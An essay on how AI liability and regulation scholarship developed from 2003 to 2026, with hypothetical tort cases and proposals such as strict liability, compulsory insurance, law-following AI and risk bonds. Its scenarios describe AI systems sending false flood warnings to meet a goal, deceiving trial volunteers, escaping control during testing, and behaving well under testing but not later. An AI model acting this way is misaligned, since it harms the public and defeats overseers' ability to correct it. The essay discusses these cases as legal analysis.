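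In May 2003, Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Singularity Institute (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute from 2013), was arguing by email with Bill Hibbard, a University of Wisconsin scientist who thought the institute had overlooked politics. Hibbard objected to a passage in *Creating Friendly AI*, one of the institute's documents. The passage predicted that if anyone got Congress to regulate AI, the resulting rules would be unworkable. In his reply, *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, Yudkowsky (2003) reproduced the objection and challenged Hibbard to "Name one specific regulation, in enough detail to make it enforceable". He said that no supporter of AI regulation had yet been able to do this.

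Hibbard (2003), in a reply with the same title, admitted that he had no practical experience of regulation or law enforcement, but drafted a rule. Any machine that could learn and could do more than about a million billion calculations a second would have to start with human happiness as its only goal. It would recognise happiness from people's faces, voices and body language. Hibbard proposed enforcing the rule mainly through hardware. Only a few factories can make advanced chips, so the government could require chips that stop working when someone links too many together without an inspection certificate. Police could also recruit informers, since a large project employs many people and some will quarrel. An international body would coordinate inspections, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear material.

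The enforcement plan now looks far-sighted, because governments have since used computing power to decide which AI systems to regulate. The weak part was the goal that Hibbard's rule would have legally required every developer of a powerful machine to use. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), a chapter in an Oxford University Press book, Yudkowsky used an earlier version of Hibbard's idea to show how such a goal can go wrong. A machine that learned about happiness from smiling faces might value the smiles themselves, and a powerful enough one might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces.

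The chapter also sorts strategies for reducing the danger by how many people must cooperate. Yudkowsky thought that strategies needing everyone's cooperation were hopeless. Legislation needs only a majority, and his examples were laws requiring researchers to report publicly how they planned to keep their systems friendly, or penalising those whose systems caused damage. Such laws wouldn't prevent every mistake, but they might be enough if most AIs were well designed and could protect people from the others, and if the first AI couldn't cause a catastrophe by itself. Yudkowsky doubted the second condition because he thought an AI might improve itself very quickly, so he put more hope in a single capable group getting the design right.

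This is a good argument against relying on penalties after the damage, but a weaker one against rules that apply beforehand. An inspector could stop a project on seeing that its engineers don't know how to build a safe AI, even if the inspector doesn't know either. Yudkowsky eventually took a similar view. In a *Time* article in March 2023, he called for a worldwide limit on the computing power anyone may use to train an AI, and for governments to track the chips. These proposals are close to the enforcement plan he had been offered twenty years earlier.

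### Bostrom's principle

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom discussed governments mostly as competitors. A government might discover a promising AI project and take it over, or a race between countries might lead them all to neglect safety. His main proposal with any legal content was the "common good principle", that people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity. Organisations would adopt it voluntarily at first, and states might later put it into laws and treaties. A company could promise, for example, to share any annual profit above a trillion dollars with everyone on Earth.

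Bostrom said that somebody would eventually have to turn this principle into specific requirements that others could verify. Lawyers routinely do this kind of work, but he didn't discuss how it might be done. The book has almost nothing on liability or licensing, and doesn't appear to draw on robotics law.

Others in the community took regulation more seriously. "Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk", by Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy, which the institute issued in 2013, surveyed proposals for dealing with dangerous AI and included sections on regulating research and giving up the technology. It cited McGinnis, the law professor who preferred funding safe AI to restricting dangerous AI. So the community knew some legal work, but McGinnis wasn't one of the We Robot scholars.

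The two groups also published in different places. Robotics lawyers mostly wrote for law reviews, which few computer scientists read. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues published *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* through their own institute. It summarised the danger of an "intelligence explosion", in which machines keep designing cleverer machines. Bostrom's 2012 paper on the motives of superintelligent machines appeared in *Minds and Machines*, a philosophy journal. Vladeck found Bostrom's paper, but a lawyer who searched only law reviews would have missed nearly all of this work.

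### Twenty-five AI researchers

Mainstream AI researchers, most of whom belonged to neither group, had studied both subjects by 2009. In 2008, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), commissioned a panel on the long-term future of AI. According to AAAI, the panel had 25 members and three subgroups. David McAllester chaired the subgroup on control, Milind Tambe chaired the one on disruptive advances, and the computer scientist David Waltz chaired the one on ethical and legal challenges.

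The panel had no law professors. The member closest to the field was Edwina Rissland of the University of Massachusetts, a computer scientist who built programs that reason from legal cases. She and Waltz were both on stage when the panel presented its work that July, according to IJCAI's *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009). Another member, the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, helped write the British principles of robotics the following year.

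After months of emails and phone calls, the panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had agreed on rules for genetic engineering in 1975. *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) summarises the groups' discussions. The legal group considered machines that might one day choose medical treatments or targets for weapons, and asked who would be liable if one behaved in a harmful way that nobody had foreseen. It also considered how people might react to machines that appear to care about them but feel nothing. Calo presented both problems at We Robot five years later, calling them emergence and social valence. The legal group wanted more research and recommended involving ethicists, psychologists and legal scholars.

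McAllester's group considered the possibility of losing control of machines. Its members were mostly sceptical about an intelligence explosion and about any large-scale loss of control. They still wanted better ways to predict and verify what complex systems would do, and some wanted a clearer definition of "intelligence explosion". They also suggested telling the public that extreme outcomes were unlikely, and turning attention to "actionable, shorter-term challenges". These computer scientists were making an early form of the complaint that general AI is a distraction.

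This division of work was practical, but it left nobody with the job of asking what law could do about a loss of control. *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014), a plan for a study that Stanford University had agreed to host, also lists law and loss of control separately among its eighteen topics. The example under law is again liability for autonomous systems. Under loss of control, Horvitz asks whether a dangerous superintelligence is possible and what people might do in advance to make it less likely. He thought such fears deserved study even if they turned out to be unfounded, partly because research might dispel them.

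Law professors had also set the subject aside. In December 2011 Jonathan Zittrain, a scholar of Internet law, and the physicist Marin Soljačić brought together a small group at Harvard Law School, including three other law professors. According to the Berkman Center's *Computers Gone Wild*, they chose to discuss current technology instead of "futuristic predictions involving the Singularity". They talked about drones, automated share trading, and whether a machine might decide parole more fairly than a hungry judge.

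### Puerto Rico, January 2015

The first documented meeting between leading members of the two groups seems to have been a conference in San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015. Calo, Vladeck, Bostrom and Yudkowsky all attended. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Max Tegmark of MIT and others had founded the year before, organised it. Hall had spoken to both communities years earlier, but at separate events.

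The programme in Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists Calo's "AI and the law" as the first talk, on the same morning that Stuart Russell spoke about the long-term future of AI. On Sunday afternoon, Bostrom and Elon Musk were among the speakers in a session on the intelligence explosion, and Yudkowsky was on its discussion panel. The conference ended with a morning session on law. Vladeck spoke, and Calo joined a panel with Google's general counsel and Tom Dietterich, who had been on the 2009 panel.

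The description of the law session begins with the question of how legislation could best protect the AI industry and consumers. According to the description, if driverless cars halved the 32,000 deaths on American roads each year, carmakers would get 16,000 lawsuits instead of 16,000 thank-you notes. It then turns to how people can make autonomous systems do what they want, which was the AI risk community's main question, before returning to liability. None of the speakers or panellists named for the session on the intelligence explosion was a lawyer, although lawyers may well have joined in from the audience. The organisers kept the press out and promised not to share anyone's remarks without permission, so there is no public record of what Calo and Bostrom thought of each other's work.

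The participant biographies in the Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015) describe Calo as a scholar of robotics and the Internet, and Daniel Dewey as a research fellow on machine superintelligence. Howie Lempel already had ties to both groups, having taken leave from Yale Law School to work on global catastrophic risks for the charity evaluator GiveWell. Boden was also a participant.

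Calo's article, with its one-page caveat about general AI, came out later in the same year as the conference. By then he had spent a weekend with the people who worried about general AI most, so lack of contact with them can't explain the published caveat. Lack of contact could still have influenced the paper he presented in April 2014.

### Where the research agenda put law

The conference led to an open letter and a longer document, *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (2015), which Russell, Dewey and Tegmark drafted. They thanked Calo for his feedback and cited both his We Robot paper, for the question of whether existing cyberlaw should deal with AI, and his proposal for a Federal Robotics Commission.

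Both citations are in the part about short-term research, which also covers driverless cars, autonomous weapons, privacy, and how to compare possible policies. The part about long-term research discusses machines that outperform people at most mental tasks, under the headings verification, validity, security and control. The law comes up there only as an example of something that would be very hard to program. The three authors explain that nobody could write a whole body of law into a machine's goals, and that a literal version would work badly anyway because legislators expect people to interpret laws flexibly.

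When the AI risk community did include robotics law, it grouped it with self-driving cars and drones, as the lawyers themselves had done. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) kept this grouping in the version they published in *AI Magazine*.

The references in the January version suggest that its authors knew the AI risk literature much better than the legal literature. They cite six technical reports that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had issued in about a year. On whether autonomous weapons can comply with humanitarian law, they cite an *American Journal of International Law* article about "autonomous institutional arrangements", which are the bodies that run environmental treaties. Someone presumably found the article by searching for the word "autonomous". The other legal references are more sensible, including one to work by Anderson and Waxman on weapons.

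The open letter was much shorter and vaguer. The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* names law among the fields that should contribute, and more than 8,000 people signed, including Calo. According to Robohub's *A responsible approach to artificial intelligence* (2015), he wanted algorithms that don't "discriminate against people who are disadvantaged or people of color". Other signatories were worried about human extinction. The wording was broad enough for both concerns, which helps to explain the number of signatures, but it did not resolve the disagreement.

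Zittrain and Soljačić held a second workshop at Harvard in February 2016, this time with Tegmark as a co-host. Soljačić had been in Puerto Rico between the two workshops. Bates reports in *Computers Gone Wild* that one of the four sessions covered the risks of human-level AI, which the first workshop had excluded. Participants disagreed about when such machines would arrive and whether people could lose control of them. The session on law was separate and covered algorithms that help courts decide on bail and parole.

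### Scherer's certificates

The first substantial attempt to bring the two literatures together came from outside both groups. Matthew Scherer, an employment lawyer in Oregon, published "Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems" in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology* in 2016. He took the problem of foreseeability from the liability scholars and the problem of control from Bostrom and others.

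Scherer distinguished two ways of losing control. In a loss of local control, the people legally responsible for a system can no longer control it, but somebody else might. In a loss of general control, no human can. Tort lawyers had written mostly about loss of local control, and the AI risk community mostly about loss of general control.

He also explained why AI is harder to regulate than a nuclear power station or a car factory. People can develop it without large visible facilities, and the developers may live in different countries. They may build a system from components that other people designed for other purposes, and an outsider who examines the finished product may not be able to tell how it works. An agency could therefore easily miss a dangerous project. (Hibbard's answer to this in 2003 was that the most powerful machines would need enormous computing centres, which are hard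 to hide, and on this he has turned out to be largely right.)

Scherer proposed a new agency that would certify AI systems as safe. Its purpose would include making sure that AI is "susceptible to human control" and in line with human interests. Certification would be voluntary, but if an uncertified system hurt someone, the victim could claim the full amount from any company that had helped to develop, sell or operate it, without proving negligence. If the system was certified, the victim would have to prove negligence. A company selling a household robot would therefore have a reason to submit it for testing, because a certificate could save it a great deal of money in court.

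Scherer's proposal goes well beyond Calo's commission, which could only advise. It is also gentler than a ban and doesn't require legislators to know in advance what safe AI looks like. But it relies on companies fearing lawsuits. That works for a loss of local control, where there is a victim and a court to hear the case. If a company believed that its system would make it rich or do no harm, it might skip the certificate and take the risk, and after a loss of general control it would be too late to sue. The AI risk community still noticed Scherer's work, and he discussed AI law on the Future of Life Institute's podcast *Law and Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2017).

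### Seattle, Washington and Strasbourg

Governments became interested at about the same time. On 24 May 2016, Calo and his colleagues at the University of Washington hosted the first of four White House workshops on AI, on law and governance. In Stanford CIS's *White House, University of Washington Co-host Artificial Intelligence Workshop*, he gave the example of a traveller who finds that an algorithm has put them on a no-fly list, with no file to check and no obvious way to appeal. He also said he saw no evidence to support the fear that AI might run amok or bear people ill will. In *Artificial Intelligence Law and Policy*, Calo (2017) described 2016 as a turning point because policymakers had begun to see AI as a real policy problem, which they had largely failed to do in earlier scares.

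Calo also served on the panel that wrote the first report of Stanford's hundred-year study of AI, published in September 2016. The panel found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind", since nobody had built machines with long-term goals of their own or was likely to soon.

The White House report, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, followed in October. The committee behind it agreed with most experts in industry that general AI was at least decades away, and concluded that long-term worries about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy". It reasoned that the government should do almost exactly the same things in the near term whether or not those worries were justified: deal with the safety, security and privacy problems that AI was already causing, and fund research on longer-term ones. It also recommended that officials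 watch for milestones that would show general AI getting closer.

This was reasonable advice in 2016, since most of the useful things the government could do, such as hiring experts, would have helped whether or not the fears were justified. The reasoning fails once the two cases call for different policies. For example, a limit on how powerful an AI anyone may train might be essential if the fears were justified, but would be a serious mistake if they weren't. The advice therefore depended on someone watching the milestones and changing policy in time.

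The European Parliament went a little further, then drew back. In May 2016 Mady Delvaux, a member from Luxembourg, submitted a draft resolution on civil law rules for robots. One of its recitals, the opening clauses that give a resolution's reasons, said that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity "within the space of a few decades". If people failed to prepare, this could threaten their ability to control what they had made and perhaps "to ensure the survival of the species". Few, if any, official documents on robot law from the period state the AI risk community's worry more strongly.

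Parliament adopted the resolution on 16 February 2017, by 396 votes to 123. The final recital mentions only a possibility that "in the long-term, AI could surpass human intellectual capacity". Members had removed the earlier draft's date for this and its reason for worrying about it.

Even the draft proposed little in response to its warning. Its practical proposals covered matters such as insurance for robots, a register of advanced robots, and whether the most sophisticated might become "electronic persons" responsible for damage they cause. The resolution also asked the European Commission to consider an agency that would supply technical, ethical and regulatory expertise on robotics and AI, much like the one Calo had wanted for the United States. Such an agency could have studied the danger described in the recital, but nobody gave it that task.

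### Whether the long term is a distraction

The two groups had barely met when they began to argue over which problems deserved attention. In October 2016, a week after the White House report, Kate Crawford and Calo published "There is a blind spot in AI research" in *Nature*. They argued that fears about the distant future were distracting researchers from systems already in use, and quoted the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who had written that the real problem with computers is that "they're too stupid and they've already taken over the world". They also argued that there was no agreed way to study how the systems already in use affect people.

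One of their examples was a program that predicted which pneumonia patients would develop complications. It generally worked well, but it recommended sending asthma patients home. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so the hospital had always put these patients straight into intensive care, where they did well. The program had therefore learned from the records that they were at low risk.

Crawford and Calo used the case to show that engineers need to understand the hospital as well as the data. But a researcher worried about superintelligence could have used it just as easily, because the program did exactly what its designers had asked, which wasn't what they wanted. This suggests that the two sides wanted at least some of the same research.

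Seth Baum, who runs a small institute on global catastrophic risks, made this case at more length in *AI & Society* in 2018. He called the two sides "presentists" and "futurists", and thought the division between them mattered less than the one between researchers who build AI because it is intellectually interesting and those who want it to benefit society. He placed presentists and futurists in the second group, and argued that both would gain if more of their colleagues joined it. He added that emphasising near-term problems would often make sense, because more researchers and officials cared about them.

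Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had attended the 2015 Puerto Rico conference, and his Cambridge colleague Stephen Cave argued in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019 that the division between near-term and long-term concerns about AI was misleading. They wrote that the rules and habits people adopt for today's systems will influence what they can do about later ones, and that research on making systems transparent or reliable may help with both.

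These attempts at reconciliation are more convincing for technical research and general habits like openness than for law, where near-term work may not carry over to general AI. A better rule for dividing the cost of a car crash doesn't obviously help anyone stop a machine. The Hastings Center's *Control and Responsible Innovation*, a draft report on workshops that brought both kinds of researcher together, leaves open whether work on nearer-term problems lays the foundations for controlling general AI or whether advanced systems pose challenges "of a totally different order". Calo had used almost the same phrase in 2015 as a reason to leave such systems out.

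Three experiments published in 2025 provide some evidence about the distraction claim. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich had 10,800 people in the United States and Britain read headlines about AI. Some read about AI as a threat to humanity, and others read about its immediate harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Participants were more concerned about immediate harms throughout. This counts against the idea that the public has a fixed amount of worry to divide up. But Crawford and Calo were writing about researchers, and a researcher's time and a foundation's money are limited.

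The separation has lasted. In *Now, Later, and Lasting* (2024), Horvitz, Conitzer and colleagues described a growing divide between people who focus on the short term and those who focus on the long term, and thought both mattered. In 2025 Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller measured a version of this divide, between AI safety and AI ethics, in 6,442 papers from twelve computer science conferences. They didn't look at law reviews, where the gap may well be wider. In the conference papers, more than 80 per cent of collaborations were within one field, and about 5 per cent of the papers accounted for more than 85 per cent of the links between the two. Contact between robotics law and the AI risk community in 2015 also depended on a few people, mainly Calo and Vladeck.

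## Could the robot law of 2014 have handled general AI?

If a company worth $10 billion had built a general AI in 2014 and rented it out over the Internet, the people the AI hurt would mostly have relied on tort law, because no American statute dealt with such a system. Their chances of compensation would have depended on the kind of harm. In three hypothetical cases, the AI breaks one patient's hip, costs a million commuters $40 each, or kills a million people.

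### One broken hip

A hospital rents the AI to control a lifting robot that another company makes. The robot turns a patient in a way no nurse would, and the patient falls and breaks a hip.

Robotics lawyers had prepared for almost exactly this kind of case, in which a robot running an AI company's program injures a patient. The economic loss rule bars most tort claims for lost money or data, but not claims for physical injury. Calo noted that courts had let people sue when faulty software injured them. The robot is a tangible product, so its maker faces ordinary product liability. The AI company only sells access to its program, so a product liability claim against it is less certain, but the patient can still sue it for negligence.

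Proving whose fault the fall was is harder. The doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur*, which Vladeck illustrated with Toyota's cars, goes back to an 1863 English case in which a barrel fell from a warehouse window onto a man below. He didn't have to show what the owner had done wrong, because barrels don't fall out of windows when people are careful, and the owner was better placed to explain what had happened. But a victim relying on the doctrine must first show that the defendant had exclusive control of whatever caused the injury. Calo pointed out that in a hospital with several robots, manufacturers and programmers might share control, or nobody might have it. In the case of the broken hip, the hospital, the robot's maker and the AI company can blame one another.

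The AI company will also say that it couldn't have foreseen the accident. As with the cars that learned to pull out behind buses, whether the accident was foreseeable depends on how broadly a court describes the risk. In *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, Abungu (2026) expects injured people to describe the risk in general terms and companies to focus on the particulars. The patient has the better argument, since hospitals worry about falls all the time. Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, argues that today's AI agents resemble ordinary products more than people assume, which seems right for a single injury like this one.

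Calo also suggested that legislatures could create a minor criminal offence of deploying a technology that is physically capable of a specific harm, if that harm then happens. A court could convict the hospital even though nobody there intended or expected the fall. The offence would discourage people from using dangerous machines without a good reason, but it depends on the machine having a body.

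### Forty dollars each

A delivery firm rents the same AI to plan its routes. The AI learns that the firm's vans move faster when it sends false flood warnings to the city's traffic system, which then closes roads to everyone else. Nobody at either company told it to do this. A million commuters lose about $40 each because they miss part of a shift or pay for a train.

The commuters' most obvious claim, negligence, will probably fail under the economic loss rule because they have no injuries or damaged property, however careless the AI company was. Courts limit such claims because it is hard to say where responsibility for financial losses should end. If a careless driver blocks a bridge, thousands of people lose wages, shops lose customers and the shops' suppliers lose orders. Courts also prefer businesses to divide such risks by contract. In 1994 a federal appeals court used the rule to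 stop a company from recovering money from IBM for lost data. But the commuters never had a chance to negotiate a contract with the AI company.

Calo expected robots to upset this arrangement, but a general AI that only sends messages would have left it in place, even if it caused $40 million in damage.

A claim for fraud can get around the economic loss rule, but fraud requires somebody who knew that a statement was false. No human knew the warnings were false, and the AI isn't a person anyone can sue. Even if a judge ignored the rule, each commuter would have to show that the false warnings, and not ordinary traffic, caused the loss, and a $40 loss is too small to justify hiring a lawyer. One lawsuit on behalf of all the commuters would make financial sense, but a judge might refuse to allow it because their losses differed in cause and size.

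Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* proposes that courts let people sue for economic or emotional injury when an AI behaves much as a person does in committing a serious wrong. If an AI sent commuters false flood warnings, they could sue, because a human who did the same would be committing such a wrong. A jury could also hear the case without further evidence of what the company had done wrong. Liability would still be limited, because the commuters would get nothing if the AI had merely chosen bad routes and caused a traffic jam. The test will be harder to apply when an AI does something with no close human equivalent, such as reacting to a rival's pricing program until both sets of prices rise.

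### A million deaths

In the third case, the AI escapes the company's control during internal testing and disrupts power and water supplies in several countries, killing a million people. American agencies value preventing one death at roughly $10 million when they assess safety rules, so the harm comes to about $10 trillion.

The economic loss rule does not block claims when people have died. Foreseeability may be easier to show than in the hospital case, since by 2014 the AI risk community had been publishing warnings about loss of control for years. Product liability is less useful because it applies to companies that sell things, and this company was still testing the AI on its own premises. That leaves negligence, which would require the survivors to name a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the disaster. According to Gabriel Weil, a law professor who specialises in AI governance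 and tort law, courts don't accept "you shouldn't have built it" as an answer. His summary of his own work, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, also points out that nobody can bring a lawsuit after human extinction.

Even if the courts survive and the victims win, the company can't pay for all the harm. Suppose that before the test the disaster had a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening. The expected harm was a thousandth of $10 trillion, or $10 billion. But the company has only $10 billion to lose, so it could expect to pay a thousandth of that, or $10 million. The threat of a lawsuit therefore gave it a thousandth of the proper incentive to be careful. The table shows how this incentive shrinks as the harm grows, with the same company and the same risk.

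| Harm if the accident happens | Expected harm | Expected payment | Share of the proper incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $1 million | $1 million | All |
| $10 billion | $10 million | $10 million | All |
| $100 billion | $100 million | $10 million | A tenth |
| $1 trillion | $1 billion | $10 million | A hundredth |
| $10 trillion | $10 billion | $10 million | A thousandth |

A safety measure that cost $100 million and halved the risk would prevent $5 billion of expected harm but save the company only $5 million in expected payments, so a company that thought only about money wouldn't buy it. As Weil writes in Noema, once a disaster is big enough to bankrupt the company, making it bigger costs the company nothing. Strict liability of the kind Vladeck proposed for driverless cars wouldn't help, because the calculation already assumes that the victims always win.

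Lawyers call a defendant who can't pay "judgment-proof". According to an article in Lawfare, competition makes this problem worse, because the first company to sell a very capable AI may gain an enormous advantage. The people who run AI companies also care about things other than money, presumably including their own survival, but these motives don't come from tort law and do little good if they underestimate the risk.

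### Charging for near misses

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil proposes making companies pay for a catastrophe before it happens. He compares building advanced AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger, which already carry strict liability. He would apply the same rule to advanced AI and add punitive damages, which are payments on top of compensation, when an accident nearly becomes a catastrophe.

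One of his examples is an AI that runs a clinical trial and can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it tricks people into taking part and they fall ill. The company can afford to compensate them. But the AI has shown that it will deceive people to reach its goal, and a more capable one might do so on a much larger scale. The court would therefore add a sum that reflects the catastrophe such deception could have caused. Weil would allow this only when the precautions that prevent the small harm would also make the large one less likely. If the lifting robot dropped the patient because of a cheap sensor, the company would owe only ordinary compensation, since a better sensor wouldn't help prevent a takeover.

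If the $10 billion company has a one in ten chance of a near miss, the award would have to be $100 billion for its expected payment to equal the expected harm. The company can't pay more than $10 billion, so it can expect to pay at most $1 billion. That is a hundred times as much as $10 million, but still only a tenth of the proper incentive.

American law would also have to change. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and Weil concedes that no court has based them on harm that didn't happen. Since 2003 the Supreme Court has said that few awards of ten or more times the actual damages will be constitutional, which suggests a ceiling of about $450 million if the volunteers in the clinical trial suffered $50 million of harm. Weil thinks judges have the power to drop the malice requirement and count the unrealised risk, but that legislatures are more likely to do so. Legislatures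 could also act without waiting for a case, as courts must.

In *The limits of liability* (2024), Weil admits that his scheme fails if a catastrophe is likely to come without near misses first. The AI risk community feared this because a very capable system might behave well until it was too late to stop it. He also accepts that companies might learn to avoid embarrassing small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. Ramakrishnan objects more generally that fear of lawsuits discourages companies from investigating the dangers of their own systems. An engineer's email warning that the AI might deceive people, for example, would be useful evidence for the volunteers' lawyers. This is a serious drawback because society mostly depends on those engineers to find such dangers.

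Weil's other proposal, compulsory insurance, deals with some of these problems. A company would need a policy before it could train or release an advanced AI, and the required cover would grow with the system's dangerous abilities. If no insurer would sell an affordable policy, the company couldn't go ahead. This works even without near misses, and it involves an insurer, which is more cautious than the company. But insurers can also run out of money, and none could cover $10 trillion. They also may not want the business. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes insurers pulling back from AI.

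Trout (2024) would have the government act as insurer instead. Developers of the largest models would pay a fee for each training run, based on risk and probably calculated from the computing power used. In 1996, Karnow had suggested risk-based premiums for much smaller accidents. A fee equal to the full expected harm would cost the hypothetical company $10 billion, which is all it has. It would have to make the system safer or give up the project, which is the right result if the risk estimate is correct. Someone would still have to estimate the risk, and an official who put it at 1 in 100,000 would charge only $100 million.

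### Regulating AI as a whole

The alternative is to regulate companies before anyone gets hurt. In *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Arbel, Tokson and Lin want governments to regulate AI as a technology as well as in its separate uses. They also complain that computer scientists have dominated the discussion of how to do this, to which "legal scholarship has thus far offered little." They were writing ten years after Calo presented his three qualities of robots at We Robot.

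In the third case the AI has no use yet, so no agency in 2014 would have been responsible for it. A regulator with authority over the technology could have inspected the company before the test began. Arbel and colleagues would combine this kind of oversight with lawsuits and international agreements. Their approach is precautionary, unlike Calo's plan for a robotics commission, and they justify it partly by arguing that AI may advance quickly and unexpectedly.

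*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues against laws written for particular technologies. It warns of regulatory capture and says that however fast technology moves, "the law must not chase it". Easterbrook made a similar argument about the Internet thirty years earlier. The argument works well for the broken hip, because general rules about carelessness can deal with it and a court that makes a mistake can correct it in the next case, but not for a disaster so severe that there would be no next case. Still, a special law can easily cover the wrong things, as Nevada's first definition of a driverless car did, and "artificial intelligence" is harder to define.

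### Agents that refuse to break the law

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) suggests that developers design AI agents to obey the law, refusing illegal actions even when their users order them. The paper considers agents that can match human experts at computer tasks, and so could also match them at committing crimes. The law would give these agents duties but no rights, so nobody would first have to settle the old question of whether an agent was a person.

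This would help in the second case, since sending false flood warnings is illegal and the AI would have refused to send them. Language models have weakened Russell, Dewey and Tegmark's 2015 objection that nobody could program the law into a machine. A model trained on thousands of court decisions can often give a sensible account of how a judge would apply a vague rule.

But an AI can know the law without obeying it. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, thinks the legal part of the plan is feasible but doubts the technical part, because an agent might obey the law during testing and break it later. If engineers could reliably make a very capable machine obey the law, they would already have solved much of the AI risk community's old problem of how to control it.

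Another objection is that laws can be wicked. A reader of *Law-Following AI 3*, an earlier post on the idea, pointed out that a law-following AI in the 1940s would have handed Jews over to the Nazis. A narrower rule, that agents must refuse serious crimes such as killing and hacking, would avoid some of this harm, but only if no law could also order them to help the police.

The idea is probably most useful for governments, which are often immune from lawsuits. Weil himself says something like it will be necessary there because officials respond more to politics than to the threat of damages. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (2025), O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan want governments to check that agents obey the law before giving them any official power. The proposal is still at an early stage, and O'Keefe and colleagues call their article "only a first step". But *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop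 on Law-Following AI* (2026) already has 32 authors, including Arbel and Herbosch.

### Balloons, railways and bonds

Two papers at We Robot in April 2026 returned to liability. Calo and Veronica Paternolli of the University of Verona asked whether the law should treat AI agents like hot air balloons or like railways. According to net.wars' *The railway and the balloon* (2026), nineteenth-century American law made balloonists pay for crashing in a garden even if they had done everything possible to prevent it, because nobody could steer a balloon properly. Railway companies paid only when they were negligent, because railways were more predictable, though more disruptive.

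Paternolli and Calo proposed that AI companies should get the more lenient railway rule if their agents relieved people of "shadow work", the chores that businesses have pushed onto customers, such as retrieving bank statements and proving to a website that they are human. The preliminary programme for We Robot (2026) called their paper "a case for negligence", but the final programme called it "a contingent case".

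The journalist Wendy Grossman, who writes net.wars, doubted that anyone should believe such a promise. Users were also promised that search engines and web browsers would serve them, and she thinks these now serve their owners. The bargain also has little to do with danger. An agent that fills in tax forms well may be as unpredictable as a balloon, and its usefulness to customers doesn't help a stranger it harms. The choice of rule matters a good deal for the broken hip but hardly at all for the million deaths, since the company can't pay under either rule.

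*AI Risk Bonds* (Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini, 2026) starts from the problem of paying victims. Its proposal is modelled on catastrophe bonds, which insurers use for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors lend money, which goes into a protected account. If the AI causes a type of harm that the bond describes, the money goes to the victims. If not, the investors get it back with interest, and they demand more interest for a riskier AI.

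Suppose a safe investment pays 4 per cent, and investors in a $500 million bond have a 2 per cent chance each year of losing everything. They will want at least 6.1 per cent interest. If the company halves the risk by making its AI safer, they will accept about 5.1 per cent, which saves the company roughly $5 million a year. Unlike the threat of a lawsuit, the bond rewards safety immediately, and the money for victims is available even if the company goes bankrupt.

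Investors have to judge a risk that the developers may not understand. Papyshev and colleagues rely on independent auditors to assess it. They let each company define the harm its bond covers and trust investors to punish vague definitions. They also restrict the proposal to present-day AI and leave existential threats to others. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* applies market pricing to extreme risks, for which the money is much harder to raise. A $500 million bond would cover the commuters' losses more than twelve times over, but only one twenty-thousandth of the $10 trillion. Investors would also have no reason to charge extra for the risk of human extinction, because extinction would make their other savings worthless too.

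### Which ideas of 2014 carried over

Recent scholars share Calo's belief that the government needs its own experts, but they want the experts to do more than advise. Ramakrishnan calls for public bodies or neutral outside experts who can make sure developers are investigating and reducing the risks of their systems.

Unpredictable behaviour is still the central legal problem, though scholars have begun to explain it differently. Calo treated it as a useful quality of robots. Abungu argues that AI is opaque and unpredictable because of choices its developers make, so they shouldn't be able to use those traits as an excuse. This argument is persuasive when a more predictable design was available, but less so if every known way of building a very capable system makes it opaque and unpredictable. In that case, a court might still ask why the company built the system at all.

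Strict liability has also survived, and Weil can justify it by the danger of the technology, which Vladeck couldn't do for driverless cars. It remains controversial, and Geistfeld (2026) warns in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that it could raise the cost of insurance enough to hurt the people it is meant to protect.

None of the newer proposals depends on whether an AI has a body, and Ramakrishnan's would weaken the economic loss rule that gave bodies their legal importance. Calo's plan to shield the makers of open robots has fared worst. A general AI has even less of a fixed purpose than those robots did, but Trout would make its developer strictly and exclusively liable for catastrophic harm.
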